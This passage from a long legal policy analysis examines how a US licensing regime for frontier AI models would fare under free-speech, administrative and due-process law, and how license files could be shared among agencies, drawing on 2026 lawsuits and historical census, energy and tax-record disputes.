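The argument works well for a test that counts how many practice networks a model breaks into. It works less well for a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, because examiners have to read the answers and fail the model for what the answers say. A court could call that a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. Few laws survive this standard, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that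 either group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government defend rules aimed at biological weapons, while some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents give the government better evidence than it had when they wrote.

The legal case for a license therefore depends partly on which risks it tests for. A license that tested only for Amodei's short list of catastrophic risks would be fairly easy to defend. Adding harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the EU's code of practice, would require American officials to judge which persuasion is acceptable.

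### Prior restraint and the film censors

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts distrust these orders more than punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what officials suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The usual test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

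A license restrains speech less than a ban does, because the speaker can go ahead after approval. Courts allow licensing if the procedures are good enough, and the main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinema owners to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing one without submitting it. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because an owner who disagreed with the board had to start the appeal himself, and nothing guaranteed a quick ruling.

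The Court said a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court must then decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Later cases also require definite standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. The Court has never set a single maximum period, but in 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge.

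Other licenses need fewer safeguards. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the leading opinion required a deadline for the city's decision and prompt court review, but didn't require the city to file the lawsuit. In 2002 the Court held that a neutral permit system for events in Chicago's parks needed clear standards and court review, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. The park authority had up to 28 days to decide on an application.

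If a court compared an AI license to a park permit, it would probably accept several weeks of testing and leave the developer to appeal. If it instead compared the license to film censorship, it would expect the agency to go to court. Anthropic's October draft, which requires officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model, comes closest to meeting that stricter standard. The FRONTIER Act is further from it because its orders take effect before any hearing.

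### Why Congress has to grant the power

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect especially clear permission when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to push power companies from coal toward other energy sources. The agency had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction", which the Court thought too vague for a decision that could reshape the electricity market. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is important enough to trigger the doctrine.

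*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made ambiguous statutes even riskier. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Now judges decide for themselves what the law means, although they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. A law directing Commerce to "oversee dangerous AI" would invite a dispute over whether its authority covered internal use. Congress could avoid much of this by stating which activities need permission and when officials can withdraw it.

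CAISI could not make passing its tests a licensing requirement. The statute governing its parent agency, NIST, covers technical standards and voluntary commitments but gives NIST no power to punish a company that ignores them.

Even with a clear grant of power, an agency would still face the slow rulemaking that Khan described. A significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in a second review, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. A narrower exemption, only for technical test methods, would speed up changes to the part of the rules that changes fastest and still let the public comment on who needs a license and what counts as failure.

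### Export controls

Until Congress acts, an administration has to rely on older laws. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, concludes that these laws could support parts of a licensing system but not a complete one.

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends controlled software or technical data abroad, or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. This could stop a developer from sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. But the rules generally exempt software that its owner has made freely available to the public, so they are poorly suited to preventing an open-weight release.

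They also apply poorly to online access, because customers never receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies still rely on those opinions, and that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill suggests that some lawmakers think Commerce lacks this power now. After *Loper Bright*, courts would also find a new reading of the law less persuasive because Commerce had changed its position.

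In its June letter to Anthropic, Commerce assumed that it already had the power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to control chip sales to particular customers in China, but that an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) warns that a series of individual decisions can start to work like a rule before anyone has proposed one for public comment.

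In November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used a more conventional method. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Because the chips physically cross a border, this rule avoids the question of whether using a model is an export. It also formally rescinds a Biden-era rule that would have controlled some model weights but was never enforced. Neither rule required permission to release a model inside the United States.

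### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could, for example, forbid developers to serve companies tied to a hostile government. The act doesn't cover a purely domestic release, and it exempts the import and export of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and an AI developer could argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

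The Korean War-era Defense Production Act lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, appears to have relied on the last of these powers to make developers report on training runs, the security of their model weights and safety tests. LawAI considers the main legal objections to that use weak, though the government had previously used the power mostly for one-time surveys. Mark and Scher think the risk of losing in court is too high for the government to rely on it. Even if LawAI is right, requiring developers to report does not prevent them from releasing a model.

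The President could try to use the Defense Production Act to reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing conditions. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Reserving chips also would not restrict models that were already finished. The act also lets the President approve voluntary agreements and protects participants from antitrust suits, so developers could agree to shared safety standards or even a pause, but a company that refused to sign could still release its models. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only until September 2025, so any new order would depend on a later extension.

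### Refusing and suspending a license

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to use fair procedures before it takes someone's property. A company usually has a property right in a license it already holds, but not in one it merely hopes to get. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. An AI developer would therefore have a stronger constitutional claim if the government suspended its license than if it refused to grant one in the first place.

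Congress can give applicants more protection than the Constitution requires. Ordinary administrative law already requires an agency to explain its decision and connect it to the evidence, and a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". For a refused AI license, adequate notice would identify the failed test and the evidence in enough detail for the developer to fix the model or contest the result. Classified evidence makes this harder, but the agency could give the developer an unclassified summary and show the classified evidence to the judge.

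Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize, without a prior hearing, food that officials considered rotten. But the later hearing can't be delayed indefinitely. In 1979 the Court accepted the immediate suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, but faulted New York for not guaranteeing him a prompt hearing afterwards.

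### The 2026 lawsuits

The most developed 2026 case concerns the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Military contractors couldn't do business with it, even on non-military work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying these steps "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

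Lin's August ruling permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she also found the designation arbitrary and the notice given to the company inadequate, but rejected the company's separation-of-powers claims. She noted that the government was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

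The ruling doesn't decide whether the government can require a license, and other courts don't have to follow it. But its reasoning would apply to an official who had clear authority to refuse licenses and used it to punish a critic. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but still compared its stated reasons with what officials had said and done. A developer that had not publicly quarreled with the government would find it harder to prove retaliation.

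Legion LegalTech claims in its suit over the June restrictions that Commerce exceeded both the export statute and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Showing that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority is especially important because the export statute exempts its decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported Legion's statement that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". A short order can do serious damage and end before any judge rules on it. Commerce lifted these restrictions a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

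### A license with a 30-day clock and one without

Suppose Congress considers two licensing laws that would cover the flaw-finding model. Both specify the agency, the risks and the activities that need permission. The first gives the agency 30 days to approve the model or ask a court to block it, and gives the court another 30 days to rule. The second sets no deadlines.

The first law has a good chance of surviving a speech challenge even if a court treats it like film censorship. The case would reach a judge on day 30, well short of the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected in a case about Chicago's film censorship, and the agency would have to prove the danger. The second law would let officials keep the model from the public without ever refusing it, which is the kind of open-ended restraint that *Freedman* forbids. That law might survive if a court considered it neutral, but the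 developer could still argue that it lets officials delay the models of companies they dislike.

Both laws pass that test because Congress clearly created the power. The deadline doesn't affect the agency's authority, so Commerce would still lack Congress's permission if it announced the same 30-day process under the Defense Production Act.

The first developer would know the agency's case by day 30 and could answer it in court. The second developer would have no decision to appeal and could only ask a judge to order the agency to decide. An indefinite suspension of a model already on sale would be even harder to defend, because the company would lose a license it already held, with no guarantee of a prompt hearing.

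Officials could defeat a 30-day limit by repeatedly calling the application incomplete and restarting the clock, so the law should let them do that only once. The limit also creates a safety risk, because under the *Freedman* approach the restraint ends if the agency does nothing. Khan's objection to OpenAI's deadline rule therefore applies here too. Congress could let the agency ask a judge for one short extension if it can show what remains to be tested.

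## What a licensing file contains and how it reaches others

To decide on the flaw-finding model within 30 days and defend the decision in court, the agency would need most of its evidence before that period began. It would therefore build a file on each large developer over several years, and much of each file would describe people who never applied for a license.

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect much of this information and carry out President Biden's since-revoked executive order (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, developers would have reported their training runs, including those planned for the next six months, who held the model weights, and how the models did in tests on biological weapons, software flaws, influence campaigns and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters would have reported each cluster's location and total computing power.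 A company that no longer met the reporting conditions would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

Other designs would add to the file. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, outlines a security regime that includes security plans, inspections, incident reports, government break-in tests and reports from whistleblowers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power verify their customers' identities and record how much they use. These companies already hold billing details and basic technical data, which are probably enough to recognize a large training run and estimate its size. However, they can't tell what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

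In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examine logs of what AI agents do and say enforcers will need ways to identify people who use agents to cause harm. A developer that reports such a person might attach the whole conversation with the agent.

| Record | Whom it exposes | Who else would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute logs | The developer and its cloud company | Competitors, tax authorities, export-control officers |
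| Evaluation results | The developer, and owners of software in which the model found flaws | Intelligence agencies, attackers, plaintiffs' lawyers |
| Security plans | The developer and the staff who guard the weights | Thieves, foreign governments |
| Incident reports | Engineers and managers named in them, and the victims | Prosecutors, plaintiffs' lawyers, journalists |
| Staff names and whistleblower statements | Employees, the person who complained and anyone she accused | Immigration officers, foreign recruiters, the employer |
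| Identity checks by cloud companies | Customers, including many who never train a frontier model | Police, tax authorities, sanctions officers |
| User conversations attached to misuse reports | The user and anyone the user wrote about | Police, immigration officers, opponents in a lawsuit |

Whether a later use counts as reuse depends on how broadly the agency described its purpose. In 2024 the Commerce Department said it wanted safety results partly to learn which models military suppliers could rely on. If a licensing agency described its purpose that broadly, it could pass test results to a weapons program without that counting as reuse.

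### Sharing business information between agencies

Federal agencies may generally share business information with each other unless a statute forbids it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority face dismissal and up to a year in prison, but courts and government lawyers have mostly read the act as a ban on disclosure to the public rather than to other agencies.

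In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), the Justice Department concluded that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could show the companies' confidential reports to other financial regulators. It repeated its earlier view that only legislation that "leaves no doubt" can stop agencies from sharing information they need for their official duties. The department's legal opinions guide the executive branch but don't bind courts, and here it didn't decide whether the Trade Secrets Act ever applies to sharing between agencies.

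The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 explicitly allows an agency to share information from a "collection of information" if no other law conflicts with the disclosure, and the White House budget director may order it to do so. Agencies had less freedom to share before Congress passed the act. In August 1980, the Justice Department (1980) found no law authorizing car-safety regulators to give confidential business files to the Federal Trade Commission for an investigation.

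A year later, the Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) applied the new act to export-license files. The export law required Commerce to withhold licensing information from the public, but Justice's lawyers decided that this didn't prevent Commerce from sharing the files with police and intelligence agencies. An AI law that only exempted license files from FOIA would probably allow the same sharing.

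Officials who receive a file under the act face the same penalties for leaking it as the officials who collected it. But the act's sharing rule doesn't stop them from using the file against the developer.

The act covers only part of a license file. It applies to information only if an agency put identical questions or requirements to ten or more people or companies, according to the definition in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell short of that number, and Khan counts only about five frontier developers. However, the regulations treat any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as reaching ten or more, so the act would probably cover a standard license application, though probably not an examiner's questions to one developer about one model.

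The agency would need another legal basis to share those answers, which may be easy to find. For the mortgage companies, the Justice Department relied on broad language in the regulator's statute, including a provision that let the regulator use other agencies' staff and information.

### Records about people

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives personal records more protection. It forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without their written consent, even to another agency, although the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists a dozen exceptions. The act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover an engineer on a temporary work visa, whose file might interest immigration officers most. It also covers only records that an agency looks up by name or another personal identifier, so an incident report filed under the model's name might fall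 outside it.

The most flexible exception is for a "routine use". *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) explains that this means sending a record outside the department for a purpose compatible with the reason the agency collected it. The act doesn't define "compatible". To add a routine use, an agency publishes a notice of who will receive the records and why, reports the change to Congress and the White House budget office, and waits 30 days. It must consider public comments but doesn't have to answer them or notify people whose records it already holds.

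Suppose the licensing agency collected a list of everyone with access to a model's weights to prevent theft. It could easily defend a notice that let it tell the FBI about a suspected thief. A notice that let tax officers search the list for engineers with undeclared stock income would be much harder to defend as compatible with that purpose, but someone might have to sue to stop it. The privacy advocacy group EPIC complains in *The Privacy Act of 1974* that agencies have exploited this exception to get around the act's limits on sharing.

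Agencies within the same department don't need a routine use to share records. An official who needs a record for her work can get it from another office without public notice or a log entry, and her purpose needn't be compatible with the one the record was collected for. The choice of department therefore affects who can see a licensing file. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would put the regulator in Commerce, which also enforces export controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its powers to Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agencies.

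When an agency discloses a record outside its department, it generally has to log the disclosure, and the person the record is about can usually see the log. According to the Justice Department, that right doesn't cover disclosures for law enforcement, so an engineer might not learn that a prosecutor has her file until the prosecutor uses it.

### The order against information silos

In March 2025 President Trump required agencies to share records rather than just permitting it. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so that they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies must also let records move between them and help combine those records. The order gave agency heads 30 days to withdraw or change any guidance that hindered this sharing.

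Combining records can expose wrongdoing. If a developer told the licensing agency that its model had failed a security test, then told the Pentagon that it had passed, an official with both files could spot the lie. POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, objects that the order "enables deportation goals at the expense of privacy".

The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so it can't override a statute that forbids sharing. A promise of confidentiality in agency guidance gives much weaker protection, because the agency head can withdraw it. Regulations take longer to change, but the order also told agencies to list the regulations that restrict access to data and recommend which ones to eliminate. A developer therefore needs to know whether its protection comes from a statute, a regulation or a guidance document.

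Most license files do not concern wasted public money, and an official who wanted a file for another purpose would need a different legal basis. But an application that exaggerated a model's safety could count as fraud.

The order also seeks "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal funds. New York charges its AI oversight costs to large developers, so its files may fall outside that clause unless the oversight office also accepts federal money. A December 2025 House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute, so a later president could not simply revoke it.

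### Courts, intelligence agencies and Congress

A federal prosecutor can often get another agency's file by asking for it. If she needs a subpoena, the Justice Department considers the subpoena enough authority for a disclosure that the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise forbid. State courts generally can't force a federal agency to hand over its records, so state prosecutors may find it easier to subpoena the developer.

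Police generally need a warrant to make a communications company hand over the content of private messages. But if a developer has attached a user's conversation to a misuse report, police might get it from the agency without a warrant. The user could challenge this in court, but might not learn about it until they are charged with a crime.

Intelligence agencies can use the same sharing rules as police, as the 1981 opinion on export licenses shows. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand a customer's name and billing records from a communications company without a judge's approval, but not the content of messages. The letter often forbids the company to tell the customer.

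An agency can find it harder to refuse Congress. The export law that the department examined in 1981 required Commerce to give its license files to any committee with jurisdiction that asked for them. A committee could publish confidential information only if its full membership decided that secrecy was against the national interest. The Privacy Act also has an exception for Congress. Barnes and Bernstein warn that records can lose their legal protection after an agency hands them over. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say at a hearing, so a member who disagreed with the committee could read out a test result.

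### The public, private lawsuits and leaks

FOIA probably exposes fewer business secrets than these official demands do. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that an agency may withhold commercial information as confidential at least when the owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy (Congressional Research Service, *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information*, 2019). FOIA itself would let the agency release such information anyway, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids this, and a company can sue to prevent it (Justice Department, *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4*, 1985). A journalist's request for a model's training budget would probably fail, but a request for the number of applications the agency had refused would have a better chance.

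People who sue a developer can demand relevant documents from it before trial, in a stage called discovery. That includes the incident report and the emails behind it, so they don't need the agency's copy of the report. A judge can order their lawyers to keep the documents confidential, but the lawyers can still use them in the case.

When an agency requests a record in writing, an official can ask about the purpose and refuse. If agencies share a database, an investigator can type in an engineer's name and see her license file next to her tax and visa records, without any official deciding whether to disclose them. Access controls and search logs can reduce this danger, but only if someone checks them.

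Legal restrictions do not stop thieves. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and information from staff vetting. The agency found no evidence that they had stolen the data, but it warned companies and individuals that the hackers could have seen it.

Even if the agency never disclosed anything, it wouldn't control every copy. The developer keeps what it filed, an independent evaluator keeps its notes, and the cloud company keeps its billing records. An evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but that usually doesn't defeat a subpoena. Evaluators and cloud companies also have less reason than the developer to pay lawyers to resist. If a law protects only the agency's copy, investigators might go to one of these companies instead.

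### How reuse affects candor

If the developer finds a way around the filter on its flaw-finding model and tells the agency, the two can agree on a fix early. In this example, the faster approval is worth $10 million, but there is a 20% chance that someone later reuses the report in a way that costs the company $100 million. The expected cost of reuse is therefore $20 million, so disclosing leaves the company $10 million worse off on average than staying silent. Disclosure breaks even if the chance of reuse is 10%, and at 5% it leaves the company $5 million better off on average.

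The legislature could also punish concealment. Disclosure would then pay when

B + qF > pL

where B is the benefit of faster approval, q is the chance that the agency discovers a concealed flaw, F is the fine, p is the chance of reuse, and L is the loss from reuse. This assumes that a hidden flaw costs the company nothing unless the agency discovers it. With the same benefit and loss as before, the results are:

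| Chance of reuse | Fine for concealment | Chance of discovery | Average gain from disclosing instead of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | – | −$10 million |
| 5% | None | – | +$5 million |
| 20% | $3 million | 10% | −$9.7 million |
| 20% | $3 million | 100% | −$7 million |
| 20% | $100 million | 10% | $0 |
| 20% | $600 million | 10% | +$50 million |

A $3 million fine, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York, makes little difference here even if the agency always discovers the flaw. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue and would make disclosure the better choice even with a low chance of discovery.

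But a large fine, like a capability trigger, can discourage a company from looking for flaws. With the $600 million fine, a company that knows about the flaw expects to lose $10 million by disclosing it and $60 million by hiding it. A company that never looked risks neither loss. Mandatory tests help only with flaws that somebody thought to test for. A firewall that cut the chance of reuse to 5% would make finding and reporting the flaw worth $5 million, before the cost of the search.

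The firewall has to cover the most likely kinds of reuse. Suppose the 20% consists of 12 percentage points from other agencies, 4 from private lawsuits, 2 from Congress and 2 from a breach. A rule that stopped other agencies from using the report would reduce the total to 8%, and disclosure would leave the company $2 million better off. A rule that only prevented release under FOIA would change almost nothing. Blocking the lawsuits as well would further encourage candor, but some of the $100 million might be compensation that the company owes to people its model harmed.

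An individual engineer may stay silent even when the company would gain from a report, because she receives little of the $10 million and could lose her job or face a criminal charge.

Aviation provides some evidence about how employees respond to protection. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and generally protected those who reported their mistakes promptly. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, counted 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft getting too close rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events. The Danish system also punished controllers who failed to report, so these figures don't isolate the effect of protection.

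Companies have also confessed more often when they were guaranteed protection. Under a US policy from 1978, companies that confessed to price fixing could ask for leniency, but prosecutors had wide discretion to refuse, and about one company a year applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. Price-fixing fines grew during the same period, which gave companies another reason to confess.

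The 1993 policy encouraged disclosure without protecting companies from their customers' lawsuits, so a firewall may not have to prevent every kind of reuse to do the same. But a price-fixer also had to worry that another member of the conspiracy would confess first, a worry that an AI developer that finds a flaw in its own model usually doesn't have.

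## What happened when other agencies asked for protected records

Companies will share sensitive information with a licensing authority only if they expect it to keep its promises to protect their records. AI licensing is too new to have a track record, but census, energy, tax and transport agencies have made similar promises, and other officials later asked for the records.

### The census in wartime

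American census officials began promising confidentiality to businesses in the late nineteenth century, because owners feared that tax collectors, regulators and competitors would see their answers. In 1910 President Taft issued a proclamation assuring the whole population that the census had nothing to do with taxation or with enforcing any law. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) uses government archives to trace what happened next. During the First World War, officials used answers from the 1910 census to find men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that Taft's proclamation lacked the force of law. In 1929 Congress wrote protection for both individuals and businesses into the census statute.

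Ten years later the FBI proposed opening census answers to the intelligence agencies. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, organized the opposition, and President Roosevelt dropped the plan. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire, and his successor, J.C. Capt, quickly revived the idea. His proposal stalled in the House until the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 Congress made it part of the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give any record in the department to any agency that wanted it "in connection with the conduct of the war", even if other laws prohibited sharing it.

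The Census Bureau helped the government find Japanese Americans, partly by releasing block-by-block figures on where they lived in California and six other states, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Bureau, points out in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that these figures identified no individual. But they showed the military which blocks to search, so a rule against naming people gives little protection when officials plan to detain a whole group.

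The Bureau also released names. On August 4, 1943, the Treasury Secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service was investigating reported threats against Roosevelt, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The list covered fewer than 80 people, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. Anderson and Seltzer concluded that the disclosure was legal under the 1942 act, but Fordham University reports that they asked the Bureau to disavow its past denials. They found the evidence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, since the Bureau had no record of the disclosure.

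Most of the requests that Anderson and Seltzer found concerned businesses, and many concerned war production. They documented nine releases between August 1942 and November 1945 and think there were many more, because three agencies alone made at least 31 requests in about three months of 1942. In one case, the Treasury wanted the addresses of shops to send them war bond posters. Commerce told the Treasury that the rules required its Secretary's signature, but started sending the lists almost three weeks before the signed letter arrived.

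The wartime power lapsed in March 1947, and the 1929 protections applied again. When the Munitions Board asked for factory data later that year, it had to let the Bureau get each company's consent first.

### Oil company files at the Bureau of Mines

Another 1942 law, the Federal Reports Act, lasted longer. It was meant to spare companies from answering the same questions for several agencies. It let an agency pass on confidential information if the recipient could demand that information itself and the law set criminal penalties for refusing. Government statisticians thought this would let two statistical agencies share a survey. The Justice Department thought it also qualified as a recipient, because a grand jury could subpoena a company's files.

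Oil companies voluntarily gave figures to the Bureau of Mines. They could check a box on the Bureau's form to keep their answers confidential, except from defense agencies. Gasoline prices rose sharply in January 1957, after Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal had disrupted oil supplies. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department, which ran the Bureau, for all its petroleum files to help a grand jury investigate price fixing.

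Interior refused at first, but agreed that September after Brownell asked again. Brownell had said that his staff would only study the files, and that the departments would later discuss which ones to use. By April 1958 the Justice Department wanted copies of individual companies' forms. The Bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, suggested that Justice subpoena the companies instead. He warned that the survey would be worthless if even one large company stopped answering.

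The White House budget office oversaw federal statistics, but its staff decided they lacked the authority to stop the transfer. One of them, Peyton Stapp, wrote in an internal memo that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". In 1960 a judge acquitted the 29 oil companies that the government had charged. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the Bureau's data played any part in the trial.

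### St. Regis and the copy in the filing cabinet

Other agencies could not use the Federal Reports Act to get the Census Bureau's own files, because the census statute protected those files separately. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for them anyway while investigating possible antitrust violations. Edwin Goldfield, an assistant director at the Bureau, refused. He suggested that the FTC copy the census form, put its own name at the top and send it to the companies.

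According to Goldfield's later account, the FTC's staff disliked this idea. They believed that companies had answered the census honestly because confidentiality was guaranteed, and would be more guarded with a regulator. The guarantee had made the records more useful to the officials it was supposed to exclude. Prosecutors could want an AI developer's candid report to a licensing agency for the same reason.

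The FTC then learned that the Bureau sent companies a spare form so they could keep a copy of their answers, and it began demanding those copies. The St. Regis Paper Company refused, citing the form's statement that the report could not be used "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". One federal appeals court had already protected another company's copies, but a different appeals court ruled against St. Regis.

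In the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), six of the nine justices sided with the FTC. The census statute restricted what Commerce Department employees could do with a report but did not mention a copy in the company's files. The majority compared the census report to a tax return, which the tax authorities must keep confidential even though a court can order the taxpayer to produce a copy. Neither the wording on the census form nor a presidential proclamation could add protection that Congress had left out. The FTC could also have ordered the company to supply the same facts in a new report.

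The Court also upheld a penalty of $100 a day for defying the FTC's orders. By April 1960 St. Regis had handed over everything except the census copies, but the penalty continued until February 1961. Justice Hugo Black reasoned in dissent that the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so a promise not to use census reports for those purposes must have been meant to bind the rest of the government. The Commerce Department and the budget office also wanted the copies protected, and the Solicitor General, who argued the government's case, had himself concluded that the FTC could not demand them.

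While the case was pending, the Bureau's director complained that some of the largest companies that reported to it had stopped filing certain reports and that others were more reluctant to answer voluntarily. He had a reason to emphasize the damage, because he was trying to persuade the Justice Department to drop its demands. But a claim that reports are missing is easier to verify than a general warning that companies will become less candid.

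Congress took up the question at hearings in the summer of 1962, which the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service published as *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to open the originals to antitrust investigators as well, saying that departments of the same government should not have to play "blind man's buff". Congress instead sided with the statisticians. Under an amendment that President Kennedy signed on October 15, nobody can use legal process to obtain a company's retained copy of a census report or, without the company's consent, use it as evidence.

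The amendment closed the gap but still let investigators obtain the underlying facts. They can order a company to state its sales, but they can't use its census form as evidence in court. Congress tightened the statute further in 1976, when, Anderson notes, it removed most of the language that had allowed the release of individual census records.

### The Justice Department and energy statistics

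The Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the Department of Energy, collects detailed figures from energy companies. In 1979 eight large companies challenged an order to file one of its financial surveys. EIA's guidelines already let the Justice Department and the FTC get data on named companies by asking in writing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979). The companies lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 1981. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, worried that a survey with 7,200 questions could give antitrust enforcers an almost unlimited way to search companies' affairs.

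About ten years later, the Justice Department asked EIA for individual companies' figures while investigating possible price fixing after a rise in oil prices. EIA refused because it considered itself a statistical agency whose data should not be used for law enforcement. The Justice Department closed its investigation without the data, but on March 20, 1991, its lawyers concluded that the law governing EIA's surveys required EIA to give company data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement. EIA later repeated that conclusion in its policy for electricity surveys.

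The department that wanted the records had also written the legal opinion on whether it could have them. Anderson and Seltzer don't report that it ever received the data from that investigation, so the episode is evidence of a weak firewall but not of a disclosure.

In 2002 Congress passed a general law on statistical confidentiality. Under that law, an agency that collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics can't disclose identifiable data for anything else without the respondent's informed consent. EIA has since given that pledge for several surveys, including its monthly report on oil and gas production. An energy company therefore needs to check which pledge is on each form.

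### Tax records and deportation

American tax law has a stronger rule, Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, which makes tax information confidential unless a listed exception applies. Congress strengthened it in 1976 after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents. Many immigrants without legal status pay taxes under a special identification number and give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their addresses when they file.

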